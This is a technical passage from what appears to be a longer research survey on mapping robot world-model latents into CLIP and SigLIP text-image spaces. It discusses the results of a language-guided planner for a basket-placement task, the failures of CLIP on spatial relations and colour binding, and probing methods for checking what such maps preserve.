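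## Reading a robot world model's predictions with sentences

The example of the robot that has to put a milk carton into a basket comes from an experiment by Xie and colleagues, who kept a world model fixed and changed its readout. Their readout head is a nonlinear two-layer network that maps the averaged patch vectors through 2,048 units to SigLIP's 1,152-dimensional embedding space. They did not train a linear head, and the two alternative designs in their supplement are also nonlinear.

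Xie and colleagues fine-tuned V-JEPA 2-AC on 420 simulated demonstrations and froze it. They then trained the head on the same demonstrations, without text or labels for success or collisions. Some training pairs used features of observed frames, and others used predicted features, the kind of input the head would later receive from the planner.

### The task and the planner

Xie and colleagues moved the basket by a few centimetres and, in 56 of the 88 test layouts, placed one or two other objects on the straight route to it. They count a placement as safe if the object ends up in the basket and neither the basket nor any other object has moved by more than 10 mm or turned by more than 15°. They ran each layout three times, for a total of 264 trials.

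Every planner receives the coordinates of a release point above the basket. It then repeats these steps, up to 16 times:

1. **Predict.** Sample 500 motions of at most 7.5 cm and predict the features of the frame that would follow each one.
2. **Screen.** Discard the fifth of the motions whose predictions best match a sentence about unwanted contact.
3. **Choose.** Execute the remaining motion with the highest value of

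$$z(G(a))+w\,z(S(a))$$

Here G(a) is progress, measured as the negative of the distance that would remain to the release point after motion a. S(a) is the score from the readout. The function z subtracts the average over the remaining motions and divides by the standard deviation, which puts metres and cosines on a common scale. The weight w was 0.6 for sentences. The gripper opens once the object is within 1 cm of the release point.

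The sentences come from GPT-6 Luna, a vision-language model that sees the current camera frame but none of the predictions. It writes a target sentence describing how the scene should look after the next motion, such as the milk carton above a juice box, apart from it and near the basket. It also writes a contrast sentence with the opposite arrangement. The prompt forbids verbs of motion because SigLIP will compare each sentence with a single predicted frame. While the object is more than 12 cm from the release point, the prompt asks for clearance from obstacles, and after that for a position centred over the basket. With v(a) for the head's output, scaled to length one, the score is

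$$S(a)=v(a)\cdot(c_{\text{target}}-c_{\text{contrast}})$$

One call to the language model supplies the sentences for all 500 candidates. Apart from that call, a decision takes about 5.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent on prediction. Mapping, scoring and screening take 2 milliseconds.

### Live results

The raw readout is V-JEPA 2-AC's usual distance to a goal image. The projected readout instead takes the cosine between the head's output and SigLIP's embedding of the goal image. In live runs, where the language model looked at each new frame, the results were:

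| Score added to progress | Safe placements (of 264) | Share | Trials with a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance to the final goal image | 94 | 35.6% | 167 |
| Projected, same goal image | 185 | 70.1% | 49 |
| Sentences | 222 | 84.1% | 42 |
| Projected, staged goal images | 228 | 86.4% | 36 |

For many of the controls, Xie and colleagues used replay, in which the planner reuses sentences stored during the live sentence runs, so two readouts can be compared with the same language input. In replay, using only progress towards the release point produced no safe placements, and every trial disturbed something. V-JEPA 2-AC's original planner, which used only a goal image and no release point, completed none of 45 trials on the 15 layouts used for development.

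Staged goals consist of two images from a successful execution, one from the middle for use far from the basket and one from the end. Assran and colleagues also used intermediate goal images to pick up and place objects with real robot arms, and they suggested language as a more natural way to state goals. Staged images require someone to have already completed the task in the same layout. Sentences do not, and they did 2.3 points worse, with a 95% interval for the difference from −8.7 to 4.2, so the two may be equally good. When Xie and colleagues instead took the two images from the original demonstrations, which lacked the added obstacles, replay gave 200 safe placements, compared with 214 for sentences.

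The 14-point lead of sentences over the projected final image is weak evidence that text itself helps. With the final image, the robot ran out of decisions in 30 trials without disturbing or placing anything, usually far from the basket. A picture of the finished task is a poor guide to how the scene should look halfway. Among trials that did end in a placement, about 89% were safe with either readout, and adding the halfway image removed the lead. The lead is also less certain than one would expect from 264 trials, because all the layouts derive from 26 demonstrations. An interval that allows for this runs from −0.8 to 28.7 points.

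The language model could not do the task without the predictions. When it chose motions itself from the current frame and the release point, only 38.3% of placements were safe. The planner needed both a description of the next arrangement and a score computed from each motion's own prediction. On the development layouts, 35 of 45 trials ended in safe placements with the normal sentence readout. Shuffling the scores among the candidate motions cut this to 5, and having the language model describe the current frame instead of the desired one cut it to 11.

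Some test layouts shared a starting demonstration with the development layouts. On the 53 that did not, the safe shares were 42.1% with the raw distance, 64.2% after projection and 87.4% with sentences. The gain from projection shrinks from 34.5 points to 22.1, while the sentence result holds up.

### Differences between training seeds

Xie and colleagues trained the head twice more from different random starting weights, with the same data and settings, and chose the planning weight w afresh for each head:

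| Head | Final image, replay | Final image, live | Sentences, replay | Sentences, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 168 | 185 | 214 | 222 |
| Seed 1 | 202 | 182 | 210 | 210 |
| Seed 2 | 137 | 142 | 203 | 215 |

All three heads beat the raw distance, which made 97 safe placements in replay. But the 70.1% comes from one head, and the size of the gain depends heavily on luck in training. With the weight chosen for the original head, the seed-2 head made only 98 safe placements with the final image, no better than using no head. The sentence results varied much less, perhaps because subtracting opposite sentences leaves mainly the arrangement, whereas a goal image's embedding also reflects everything else in the frame.

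Two nonlinear heads with the same architecture and data but different seeds can lead to quite different conclusions about what a model's latents contain. An affine map fitted by least squares with a fixed ridge term would not vary with the seed, because the fit has a single solution, but it would still depend on the choice of training images.

### Why the raw distance did badly

When a planner knocks over a juice box, its predictor may have missed the collision, or its readout may have given it too little weight. To find out which, Xie and colleagues saved the simulator's state at 40 decisions and executed 100 candidate motions from each. In 33 of these states, some motions touched another object and others did not. The team used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the scores computed before the motion separated the two groups.

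The raw distance scored 0.572 over the whole frame and 0.685 over only the patches that showed obstacles. The predictions did contain information about contact, but obstacles covered only about 7 of the 256 patches, so differences elsewhere outweighed it in the whole-frame average. Finding the obstacle patches required the simulator, so this test helps explain the low whole-frame score but does not provide a usable planner.

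Other ways of measuring the raw distance didn't help. In replay, squared distance and cosine each gave 99 safe placements, and averaging the patches before comparing them gave 47. But the head gave 168 starting from the same average. Averaging shrinks the obstacles' contribution but may not erase it, and a learned map can amplify the directions where it shows up. A matrix could do this too, as the affine map did with the basket's colour in the four-image example.

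However, dilution is only part of the explanation. On the same saved states, the three heads with the final goal image reached an AUROC for contact of 0.582 to 0.630, slightly above the raw distance and well below the obstacle patches. Such small improvements might still add up over a trial. If each of nine decisions had an 89% probability of being safe, about 35% of trials would be safe throughout. At 96%, about 69% would be. AUROC also averages over all the candidates, while the robot executes only the one with the highest total.

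Part of the gain does not require a text-image space. Xie and colleagues averaged over only the eight patches that differed most from the goal image, instead of all patches, and safe placements rose from 97 to 127. This change requires no training and no simulator. With the raw distance, staging the goal images raised safe placements from 97 to 158, nearly as much as projecting the final image did.

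Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, found the same fault in other simulated tasks. They compared how much the features changed when a robot's hand moved 5 cm and, separately, when the object was left just off target. The hand's movement usually changed the features roughly 2 to 14 times as much. In DINOv2 features, patches showing the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72–79% of the squared distance, even though a linear readout of the same features could locate the object accurately. According to *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), planners had switched from pixels to latents partly because the arm dominated pixel distances, so the switch did not remove the problem.

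Sakib and colleagues found the bias in SigLIP's patch features as well, which is a reason not to credit the gain simply to SigLIP's space. However, Xie and colleagues' head is trained to match SigLIP's single embedding of the whole image, which may behave differently. Sakib and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't change the distance measure. When they aimed the planner at a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration instead of at the final frame, it solved 65 of 72 episodes, up from none. Matching the arm's next recorded position moved the object along with the arm.

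A readout cannot recover information that the latents lack. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), a world model was trained on scenes where a pusher rarely touched one of several small objects, and probes could decode neither the pusher nor the objects from its latents. In Sakib and colleagues' tasks, a learned cost gave 68% success when it scored outcomes from an exact simulator, but nearly zero when it scored a learned model's predictions, which blurred the details of contact. Fine-tuning helped Xie and colleagues with this problem. Sentences gave 35 safe placements in 45 development trials with their fine-tuned model, but 27 with the released version of V-JEPA 2-AC and a head trained on its features.

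### What the sentence scores measure

Sentences written by a language model change from one decision to the next, so Xie and colleagues also tested fixed phrases. They chose the wording using real frames, then scored predictions from other states. A pair contrasting an object far above the basket with one at the bottom of it separated the executed outcomes with an AUROC of 0.695. A pair for "above" and "below" an obstacle had an AUROC of 0.618 (interval 0.514 to 0.758), so it may be barely better than chance.

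The text-image space may be partly responsible for the weak result. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes spatial relations as a general weakness of models built on CLIP-style image encoders. Prediction errors also contribute. Xie and colleagues used the same method to score the predictions and the real frames that followed each motion, and the two resulting rankings of the candidates had an average correlation of only 0.35.

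The language model's own sentences did better. On 20 states with obstacles, they separated good motions from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the raw distance to a goal image. A good motion had to end with the object above every obstacle on the route, without touching any of them. The scores tracked the final arrangement (0.816) better than the absence of contact (0.705). This would be expected from a head trained to match the single frame after a motion, since a carton that brushes a juice box and comes to rest above it may leave much the same final frame as one that never touches it.

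The sentences about contact contributed least. The screening sentence, which describes something like a carton touching a tilted juice box, had an AUROC of 0.64 for detecting motions that touched another object. In replay, the planner made 218 safe placements without the screening step and 214 with it. This head is therefore rather unreliable for telling whether a prediction means "the carton is touching the basket". The planner as a whole still works well, and it avoids collisions mostly by favouring arrangements in which objects are far apart.

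Bad wording explains few of the remaining failures. Xie and colleagues examined the 42 live sentence trials that had a disturbance and found no evident error in the sentences in 35 of them. In six others, the robot hit an object that the sentences left out because the language model had received only the names of objects on the route.

### Opposite and neutral contrasts

Subtracting one text embedding from another cancels the offset that all text embeddings share, which could in principle account for the benefit of a contrast sentence. Xie and colleagues tested three versions of the score, and the results rule this explanation out:

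| Subtracted from the target sentence | Cancels the shared offset | Safe placements in replay | AUROC for good motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite arrangement | Yes | 214 | 0.82 |
| Nothing | No | 195 | 0.75 |
| "A photo of the [object]" | Yes | 101 | 0.63 |

The offset does not appear to be the main problem. If it were, both contrasts should beat the target sentence alone, but the neutral one halves the number of safe placements. Leaving the offset in does little harm, if any, since the difference between 214 and 195 could be chance (p = 0.20). The target alone did, however, cause more disturbances.

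The content left after subtracting the contrast sentence seems to matter more. Suppose, as a simplification, that the target embedding is a sum o + e + r + g, where o is the held object, e the other objects, r their arrangement and g the offset. The opposite sentence has −r in place of r, so subtracting it leaves 2r, the arrangement alone. The neutral sentence is o + g, so subtracting it leaves e + r. With the neutral contrast, the score therefore rewards predictions that show the basket and the obstacles prominently, whether or not the carton is well placed, and no longer rewards showing the carton. This would fit the pattern of failures, since the basket was the first thing disturbed in 76 trials with the neutral contrast and in 21 with the opposite one. A long sentence about positions also differs in style from a short caption, and that difference affects the score too.

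The neutral sentence serves the same purpose as the baseline description that Rocamonde and colleagues used with CLIP. Subtracting it ranks images in the same order as their method does at its strongest setting, α = 1, provided no image lies beyond the goal on their line. Xie and colleagues did not test the intermediate settings, which had usually worked better with CLIP. The baseline also suits a kneeling robot better than a carton among obstacles, because the robot's goal sentence adds only "kneeling" to it.

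On the 15 development layouts, the neutral contrast did almost as well as the opposite one, with 32 safe placements to 35. Its failure showed only on the larger set, so a few dozen trials may not be enough to choose between two ways of querying a latent.

### Limits and the missing linear head

The experiment covers a single family of simulated tasks, with one camera and objects that also appeared in training. The robot plans one straight motion at a time and is given the release point. When it instead had to estimate that point and the object's position from camera and depth images, the rate of safe placements with sentences fell from 84.1% to 75.0%. The simulator checks for disturbances only after each decision, so a light touch that leaves everything in place counts as safe. All the sentences came from one language model.

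A more serious limit for reading latents is that the projected readout differs from the raw one in three ways at once, with a new target space, a contrastive training objective and a nonlinear network. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the target space and the objective vary together, since all their heads map into SigLIP's space. Training a head with the same loss to match the image embeddings of DINOv2, which has no text encoder, would show how much of the gain with goal images depends on a text-image space.

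The effect of the nonlinearity is equally unknown. With a matrix, it makes no difference whether one averages the patches before or after the mapping:

$$W\Big(\frac{1}{256}\sum_j z_j\Big)=\frac{1}{256}\sum_j Wz_j$$

A nonlinear network could benefit from processing each patch before averaging, for example by responding strongly to the few patches where a carton meets a box. Xie and colleagues tried this with the final goal image, and three such heads made 164, 175 and 134 safe placements in replay, no better than the heads that average first. The heads that average first are also nonlinear, so this comparison doesn't show whether a nonlinear head does better than a linear one.

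*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compared a linear and a nonlinear readout of latents predicted by frozen world models, where the task was to reach a distant goal in a toy world of two rooms. The linear readout recovered the agent's position, and the nonlinear network estimated the number of steps to the goal. Neither produced text. With an accurate predictor, the agent reached 98% of goals using the nonlinear readout and 88% using the linear one. With a less accurate predictor, it reached 70% using the linear readout but only 34% using the nonlinear one, even after the nonlinear network was trained on predicted latents. Singh argues that the network extrapolates badly when predictions drift away from the latents of real frames, and that a linear map degrades more gently.

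The two readouts estimated different quantities, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity. It suggests that a linear head, besides being easier to interpret, could do better on imperfect predictions. Testing this on the basket task would require replacing the two-layer network with one matrix and a constant vector, training it on the same pairs, and replaying the stored sentences.

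## Distinctions that the map shrinks or removes

A map can have an R² of 1 and still lose much of what the latent represents. In the corridor example, the map lost the agent's memory of a key or a ball. If a distinction is large in the latent but barely changes the target's embedding, R² stays high whether or not the map preserves that distinction.

### An open or closed gripper

Suppose a robot's latent has two numbers. The first, p, is 1 when the arm is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The second, g, is 1 when the gripper is open and −1 when it is closed. All four combinations are equally common. The arm fills much of the camera image and the gripper's fingers only a few pixels, so the target's embedding (invented here) is

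$$y=(0.4\,p,\;0.02\,g)$$

Least squares recovers exactly these weights, and R² is 1. Opening the gripper changes the latent by 2 units but the mapped latent by only 0.04, a fiftyfold reduction. Moving the arm across also changes the latent by 2 units, but changes the mapped latent by 0.8. A map that ignored the gripper completely would still have an R² of 0.16/0.1604, or 0.9975.

A linear classifier trained on labelled frames can still use a distinction that the map has shrunk. It could give the second number a large weight and detect the gripper's state without error. A text query can't adjust its weights in this way. Suppose the embedding of "an open gripper" minus that of "a closed gripper" is (0.1, 1), which tilts slightly towards the arm's position. The score is then 0.04p + 0.02g. A closed gripper on the right scores 0.02 and an open one on the left scores −0.02, which is the wrong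 order. Along the same direction in the original latents, they would score −0.9 and 0.9, so the tilt causes the wrong order only because the map shrinks the gripper's effect relative to the arm's.

### Directions that the map sends to zero

A ResNet-50's latent has 2,048 dimensions and CLIP's embedding has 512. A matrix with 512 rows has a rank of at most 512, so it sends at least 2,048 − 512 = 1,536 independent directions to zero. If n is one of them, then

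$$W(z+n)+b=Wz+b$$

Two latents that differ only by n map to the same point, so no phrase or classifier, even a nonlinear one, can distinguish them after mapping.

This causes a loss only if the latents vary in those directions. Moayeri and colleagues point out that the effective dimension of such spaces is fairly low, because many of a latent's numbers are close to combinations of the others, or are noise. A 512-row matrix could preserve all the differences between latents if they lay within 300 dimensions, but it would have to remove some if they spanned more than 512.

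A low-variance direction can still be important. A robot touches an obstacle in few frames, so contact may add almost nothing to the variance of its latents even if the policy depends on it. Least squares can also remove a distinction when the target space has enough dimensions to keep it. In the corridor example, the map sent the memory to zero although both spaces had two dimensions.

The number of dimensions is probably not CLIP's main limit. According to Uselis and colleagues' theory, each concept needs directions perpendicular to those of the others, so 512 dimensions can hold up to 512 yes-or-no concepts. They found that each concept varies along only a few directions in the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, though the embeddings split only partly into separate concepts.

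Mapping the text into the source's space instead doesn't avoid the limit. Moayeri and colleagues tried this and found it less effective. If A is a matrix from CLIP's space to the source's, the score is

$$z\cdot(Ac)=(A^{\top}z)\cdot c$$

so it again depends on at most 512 directions of the latent.

Averaging patches is also a linear map, and it removes far more directions. Xie and colleagues average the robot predictor's 256 patch vectors, which removes about 359,000 of some 360,000 directions, and their nonlinear head can't restore them. Many of the removed directions carry little information because neighbouring patches tend to be similar, but they include most of the information about what is where.

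Moayeri and colleagues suggest, without testing it, a map that would preserve what the source's own classifier uses. With H for the classifier's weights and T for CLIP's embeddings of the class names, it would solve

$$TW=H$$

and need no images at all. For ImageNet the equation probably has no exact solution, because TW has a rank of at most 512 and a classifier for 1,000 classes can have a rank of nearly twice that. For an agent with six actions, six phrases with independent embeddings would allow an exact solution. But "turn left" would then match the policy's left-turn output by construction, and so would any other phrase put in its place. Such a map would keep what the policy uses without showing that the phrases describe it.

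### Images that CLIP embeds almost alike

A map fitted to CLIP's embeddings can be expected to preserve only the distinctions that CLIP makes. Most experiments on this question use the text-image models' own image embeddings, not embeddings mapped from another encoder.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind" pairs, which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. One pair shows a dog facing left and a dog facing right. With all vectors scaled to length one, the images in each pair are at least 0.89 apart in DINOv2 and at most 0.32 apart in CLIP, so a perfect map from DINOv2 into CLIP must bring them at least 2.8 times closer together.

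Tong and colleagues wrote questions about 150 such pairs, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. They then grouped the differences into nine types and tested text-image models on 15 pairs of each type. A model scores on a pair only if it matches both images with the right captions, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. The table gives percentages for five of the types:

| Difference | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | DFN |
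|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relations | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average of all nine types | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

DFN is a CLIP-type model with more than twice as many parameters as this CLIP. Larger models and more data improved results on colour and object state, but results on object position stayed near chance. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged only 33.3%. This suggests that "the drawer is open" is a more promising query for the robot than "the carton is left of the basket".

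The scores are rough because each pair is worth 6.7 points. CLIP's score is low partly because Tong and colleagues used a CLIP ViT-L/14 to find the pairs. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ. A text query can fail because the image embedding lacks the information or because the query doesn't retrieve information that is there, and these problems need different remedies.

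### Which object has which colour

CLIP's embeddings largely preserve the information about which colour belongs to which object. But Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in 2023 that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered bag of words, so "an orange square and a blue triangle" fits a picture no better than "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) confirmed this on rendered scenes with two objects in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped in 50–56% of cases.

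They then trained one linear probe per object to name that object's colour from CLIP's image embeddings. On scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the probes were right 96% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. The test scenes used combinations of two coloured objects that the probes had not seen. As a control, they trained encoders to represent which colours were present but not which object had which colour. Probes on those encoders' image embeddings reached 66%, so the large number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the result.

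In another test, the probes had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The words "red" and "sphere" each apply to something in the picture even when the red sphere is absent. Linear classifiers stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while text queries remained at chance.

A single matrix on the text side recovers most of the lost information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix A to raise the score

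$$x\cdot(Ay)$$

for the right caption y of image x and lower it for captions with swapped colours. Accuracy in the choice between two captions rose to 94–97% in the three sets of rendered scenes. Since $x\cdot(Ay)=(A^{\top}x)\cdot y$, the same correction works on the image side. Someone with an affine map from another encoder could therefore replace W with $A^{\top}W$ and b with $A^{\top}b$, and the whole map would remain affine.

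However, the correction matrix seems to learn particular pairings of colour and object rather than a general rule. When the training scenes contained no brown cubes, accuracy on the held-out pairings was 1.3%. Applying a matrix trained on photographs and captions also lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%.

On photographs, accuracy in choosing the caption with the right relation over one with the wrong relation rose from 63% to 82%. Some of that gain may come from the captions alone. Koishigarina and colleagues made the wrong captions by shuffling nouns and adjectives, so the matrix could learn to give odd-sounding captions a low score whatever the image. On a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent, the score for swapped words rose from 62% to 74%, so the gain isn't entirely an artefact. This shortcut doesn't work in the rendered scenes, where a caption that is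 wrong for one picture is right for another.

CLIP's embeddings therefore contain the pairing of colours with objects, and a map fitted by least squares can carry it over if the source's latents encode it linearly. But the pairing may account for little of the variance in CLIP's embeddings, as the gripper did in the example, and R² would then be almost the same for a map that keeps the pairing and one that loses it.

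### Left, right, above and below

Spatial relations are harder to recover. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested CLIP on photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. In one left-right test, CLIP matched 49.0% of the images to the correct caption, but it matched both images correctly in only 1.9% of pairs, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

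The low figure has a simple explanation. CLIP's choice depends on the sign of

$$v\cdot(c_{\text{left}}-c_{\text{right}})$$

If moving the mug changes v too little in this direction to flip the sign, both images get the same caption, which is wrong for one of them. A model that always behaves this way scores 50% on images and 0% on pairs. SigLIP scored 50.0% and 1.9%. With "on" and "under", CLIP scored somewhat higher, at 61.7% and 23.3%.

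LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes its visual input from the same frozen CLIP encoder, got 93.2% of the left-right pairs correct, so the encoder's output preserves the arrangement. But LLaVA receives 576 patch vectors, whereas CLIP computes its embedding from one summary vector. Li and colleagues therefore trained a version of LLaVA on the summary vector alone. It got 8.7% of the pairs correct, compared with 68.9% for a version given the patches and trained the same way. Even a nonlinear network with 7 billion parameters couldn't extract the arrangement from the summary vector after ordinary training.

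Some information about spatial arrangement does remain in the summary vector, though. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their text-side matrix on captions with the wrong spatial relation, using half of a similar set of photographs, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy at choosing among four captions rose from 31% to 54%, where chance is 25%. A matrix trained only on colours and objects left it at 31%. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA's broader training data, with the image encoder frozen and "left" and "right" swapped in the wrong captions, and the model got 1.0% of the pairs right. The two results are compatible if the summary vector holds only a faint trace of the arrangement, which a matrix can find when its training photographs closely resemble the test photographs.

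An affine map into CLIP's embedding space inherits this weakness because its target is CLIP's single embedding. Better phrases can't help much if that embedding hardly changes when the mug moves, but a different target might. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-type models into encoders that produce one embedding per image or caption. Compared by cosine similarity, these embeddings still outperformed CLIP's. A single vector can therefore hold spatial relations if the network that computes it preserves them. This agrees with the results for the robot planner, which failed completely when a CLIP-style video encoder replaced Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

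### Crowded scenes and similar shapes

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects a photograph contains, the lower the cosine between its CLIP embedding and the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the cosine is about the same as for images of random noise. Like the offset that text embeddings share, this mainly affects thresholds and the ranking of many frames by one phrase, because a cluttered frame can score lower for "carton" than an emptier one even if both contain a carton. Information about the objects is lost more slowly than the cosine falls. In Koishigarina and colleagues' scenes with up to ten objects, the scores of linear probes for colour fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, still well above chance.

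*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) finds that CLIP's errors with simple coloured shapes concentrate on a few similar pairs, especially pentagons and hexagons. When SigLIP searched for the image matching a description of such shapes, its first result was correct 3.5% of the time. Adding a ridge-regression step raised this to 72.3%. As with colours, most of the failures therefore appear to come from how text and images are matched, not from missing information.

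### Physical state in newer encoders

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPS*, compared newer encoders on a question closer to robotics. They gave a small nonlinear probe an encoder's patch vectors for 16 frames of a simulated robot at work, and trained it to estimate where the objects were, or where they would be one or three seconds later given the robot's actions. Averaged over all the settings, the errors were:

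| Encoder | Trained with text | Position error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Yes | 1.88 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 1.82 |
| PE-Core | Yes | 1.81 |
| TIPSv2 | Yes | 1.47 |
| DINOv3 | No | 1.34 |
| V-JEPA 2 (larger model) | No | 1.28 |

SigLIP 2 and PE-Core are far better than CLIP at zero-shot classification but hardly better at locating objects. TIPSv2, trained for closer agreement between patches and text, shows that text training and spatial detail can coexist. All the encoders hold a good deal of information about position, since their errors are well below the 10 to 16 cm that result from guessing each object's average position. The half-centimetre difference in error between SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 still matters for a robot that has to avoid touching things.

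*ALPS* measures what is lost on the way into a text-image space using dino.txt, which adds transformer blocks to a frozen DINOv2 model and trains them to match a text encoder. Liu and colleagues ran their probe on the patch vectors before and after these blocks, and the error was a third higher after them. The blocks are nonlinear and their training had nothing to do with robots, so an affine map wouldn't necessarily lose the same amount. But the loss occurred before any averaging of patches, and dino.txt still reaches 81.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, so good classification through text didn't require the blocks to keep the objects' positions intact.

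### Improving state information at the expense of text

ALPS is itself an encoder, which Liu and colleagues trained from scratch to represent physical state, match captions and allow reconstruction of the image. After this first stage they refined it on single images. A copy of the encoder receives one crop of an image, and a small network has to predict from its output the patch vectors that the unrefined encoder computes for another, overlapping crop. The refinement uses no text. They then gave SigLIP 2 and CLIP the same treatment, leaving each model's text encoder and final projection unchanged. In the table, position errors are relative to ALPS before refinement, and the other columns are percentages:

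| | Position error | ImageNet zero-shot | Finding the caption, Flickr30k | Finding the caption, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPS | 1.00 → 0.83 | 74.5 → 73.4 | 93.4 → 93.2 | 70.6 → 70.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.16 → 0.89 | 77.6 → 73.3 | 91.7 → 84.2 | 67.9 → 56.5 |
| CLIP | 1.19 → 0.90 | 68.4 → 58.2 | 81.9 → 71.0 | 52.5 → 40.7 |

All three encoders got better at representing where things are. SigLIP 2 and CLIP lost 4 to 12 points on the text tasks, while ALPS lost about one point on ImageNet and almost nothing in retrieval.

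Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model computes its image embedding. ALPS applies one matrix to every patch vector and averages the results. If refinement changes patch i by $\delta_i$, the embedding before scaling becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i W(z_i+\delta_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i Wz_i+W\bar\delta$$

so changes that average to zero over the image cancel out. SigLIP 2 uses a nonlinear pooling step and CLIP a summary vector, where such changes needn't cancel. The explanation is plausible but not proven, since ALPS's patch vectors also changed less overall. With gentler refinement, SigLIP 2's image embeddings kept an average cosine of 0.97 with the originals, slightly higher than ALPS's 0.96, yet its retrieval still fell by 2 to 3 points. As with the spacecraft that crashed despite accurate-looking latents, a high average cosine didn't guarantee that the important differences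 survived.

If the new spatial information cancels in the average, the same formula implies that it can't affect the embedding that text queries are compared with. ALPS's patches hold better state information and its embedding still matches captions, but these tests don't show that searching with a phrase like "the bowl is on the plate" retrieves the improved information. Testing that would require comparing text with individual patches or regions.

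### Probes before and after the map

To find out what a map does to an agent's latents, an engineer can start with the variables that matter for the task, such as whether the gripper is open, how far the carton is from the basket or whether a door is locked. A simulator labels these variables automatically. For each variable, the engineer can train one linear probe on the latents z, another on the mapped latents Wz + b, and a third on the target's embeddings of the same frames.

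For an affine map, a linear probe on mapped latents is itself a linear probe on the latents:

$$u\cdot(Wz+b)=(W^{\top}u)\cdot z+u\cdot b$$

A linear map can't make new information available to a linear probe. If accuracy rises after mapping, the probe on the latents probably had too few examples for the latents' many dimensions. A nonlinear head can make new information available, so a probe on its output may succeed because the head computed the variable.

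The pattern of results points to the cause of a failed text query:

| Probe on latents | Probe on mapped latents | Probe on target's embeddings | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The phrase or the text encoder |
| Works | Fails | Works | The map, or the images used to fit it |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The target does not represent the variable |
| Fails | Fails | Either | The latent lacks it or stores it nonlinearly |

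In the last case, a nonlinear probe on the latents helps to decide between the two possibilities.

Probe accuracy can hide shrinkage, because a probe can compensate with larger weights. In the gripper example, probes before and after the map would both be perfectly accurate. To reveal the shrinkage, one can train the second probe twice, once after rescaling every direction of the mapped latents to the same variance and once without rescaling but with a ridge penalty. If only the probe trained on rescaled latents works, the distinction has survived but is too small for a text query to detect reliably.

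The choice of test frames matters as much as the choice of probe. Koishigarina and colleagues' result with brown cubes is a reason to hold out whole combinations, such as an open gripper near the basket, and not just random frames. Liu and colleagues found that using objects' current positions to predict where they will be one to three seconds later gives an error of only 1.5 to 4.8 cm, because most objects don't move. For the objects that did move, the error was 13 to 32 cm. A probe for future states should therefore be scored on the parts of the scene that change.

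Probes should also be run on predicted latents if a planner uses them. In a task where an agent pushes a block, Liu and colleagues trained a probe on real frames and applied it to features that a world model predicted five steps ahead. On the real future frames, the error in the block's position was similar for SigLIP 2 (3.5 units) and C-RADIOv3, an encoder trained to imitate several others (2.7 units). On the predictions, the error grew to 12.0 units for SigLIP 2 and 5.6 for C-RADIOv3.

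### Running the policy on mapped latents

Probes cover only the variables that someone thought to label, and they don't show what the policy needs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, robot policies trained on SigLIP 2's patch vectors succeeded 81.4% of the time and those trained on DINOv3's 79.0%, although SigLIP 2 had much the larger position error. A more direct test is the round trip described earlier, in which the policy acts on latents mapped into the text-image space and back:

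$$\hat z=A(Wz+b)+a$$

Mapping back from the embedding space can lose a distinction that the forward map only shrank. In the gripper example, a second regression with a small ridge term (λ = 0.001) recovers 99% of the left-right difference but 29% of the open-closed difference, so the gripper state g comes back as 0.29 or −0.29 instead of 1 or −1. A policy that uses only the sign of g would behave normally, but one that closes the gripper only when g exceeds 0.5 would never close it.

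Reward may drop because the mapping removed information or because the returned latents differ from those the policy was trained on. One control is to reduce the original latents to their first 512 principal components, reconstruct them and run the same policy from the same starting states. If reward holds up here but drops when the latents are mapped into CLIP's space and back, the number of dimensions isn't the cause, and what CLIP represents probably is. Briefly retraining the policy on the returned latents would test whether the drop comes from their unfamiliarity. With a recurrent world model, the returned latent should replace only the policy's input. If it also replaced the model's memory, errors would build up over time and confound the test.

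### Distances between states that need different actions

The policy test gives one number for a whole task. To find out which situations suffer, an engineer can collect pairs of states in which the policy acts differently, such as a carton just above the basket's rim and one touching it, and compare their distance before and after mapping. Raw distances aren't comparable between spaces, so each needs dividing by the typical distance between two states in the same space:

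$$\rho_z=\frac{\|z_1-z_2\|}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}C_{zz}}},\qquad \rho_v=\frac{\|W(z_1-z_2)\|}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(WC_{zz}W^{\top})}}$$

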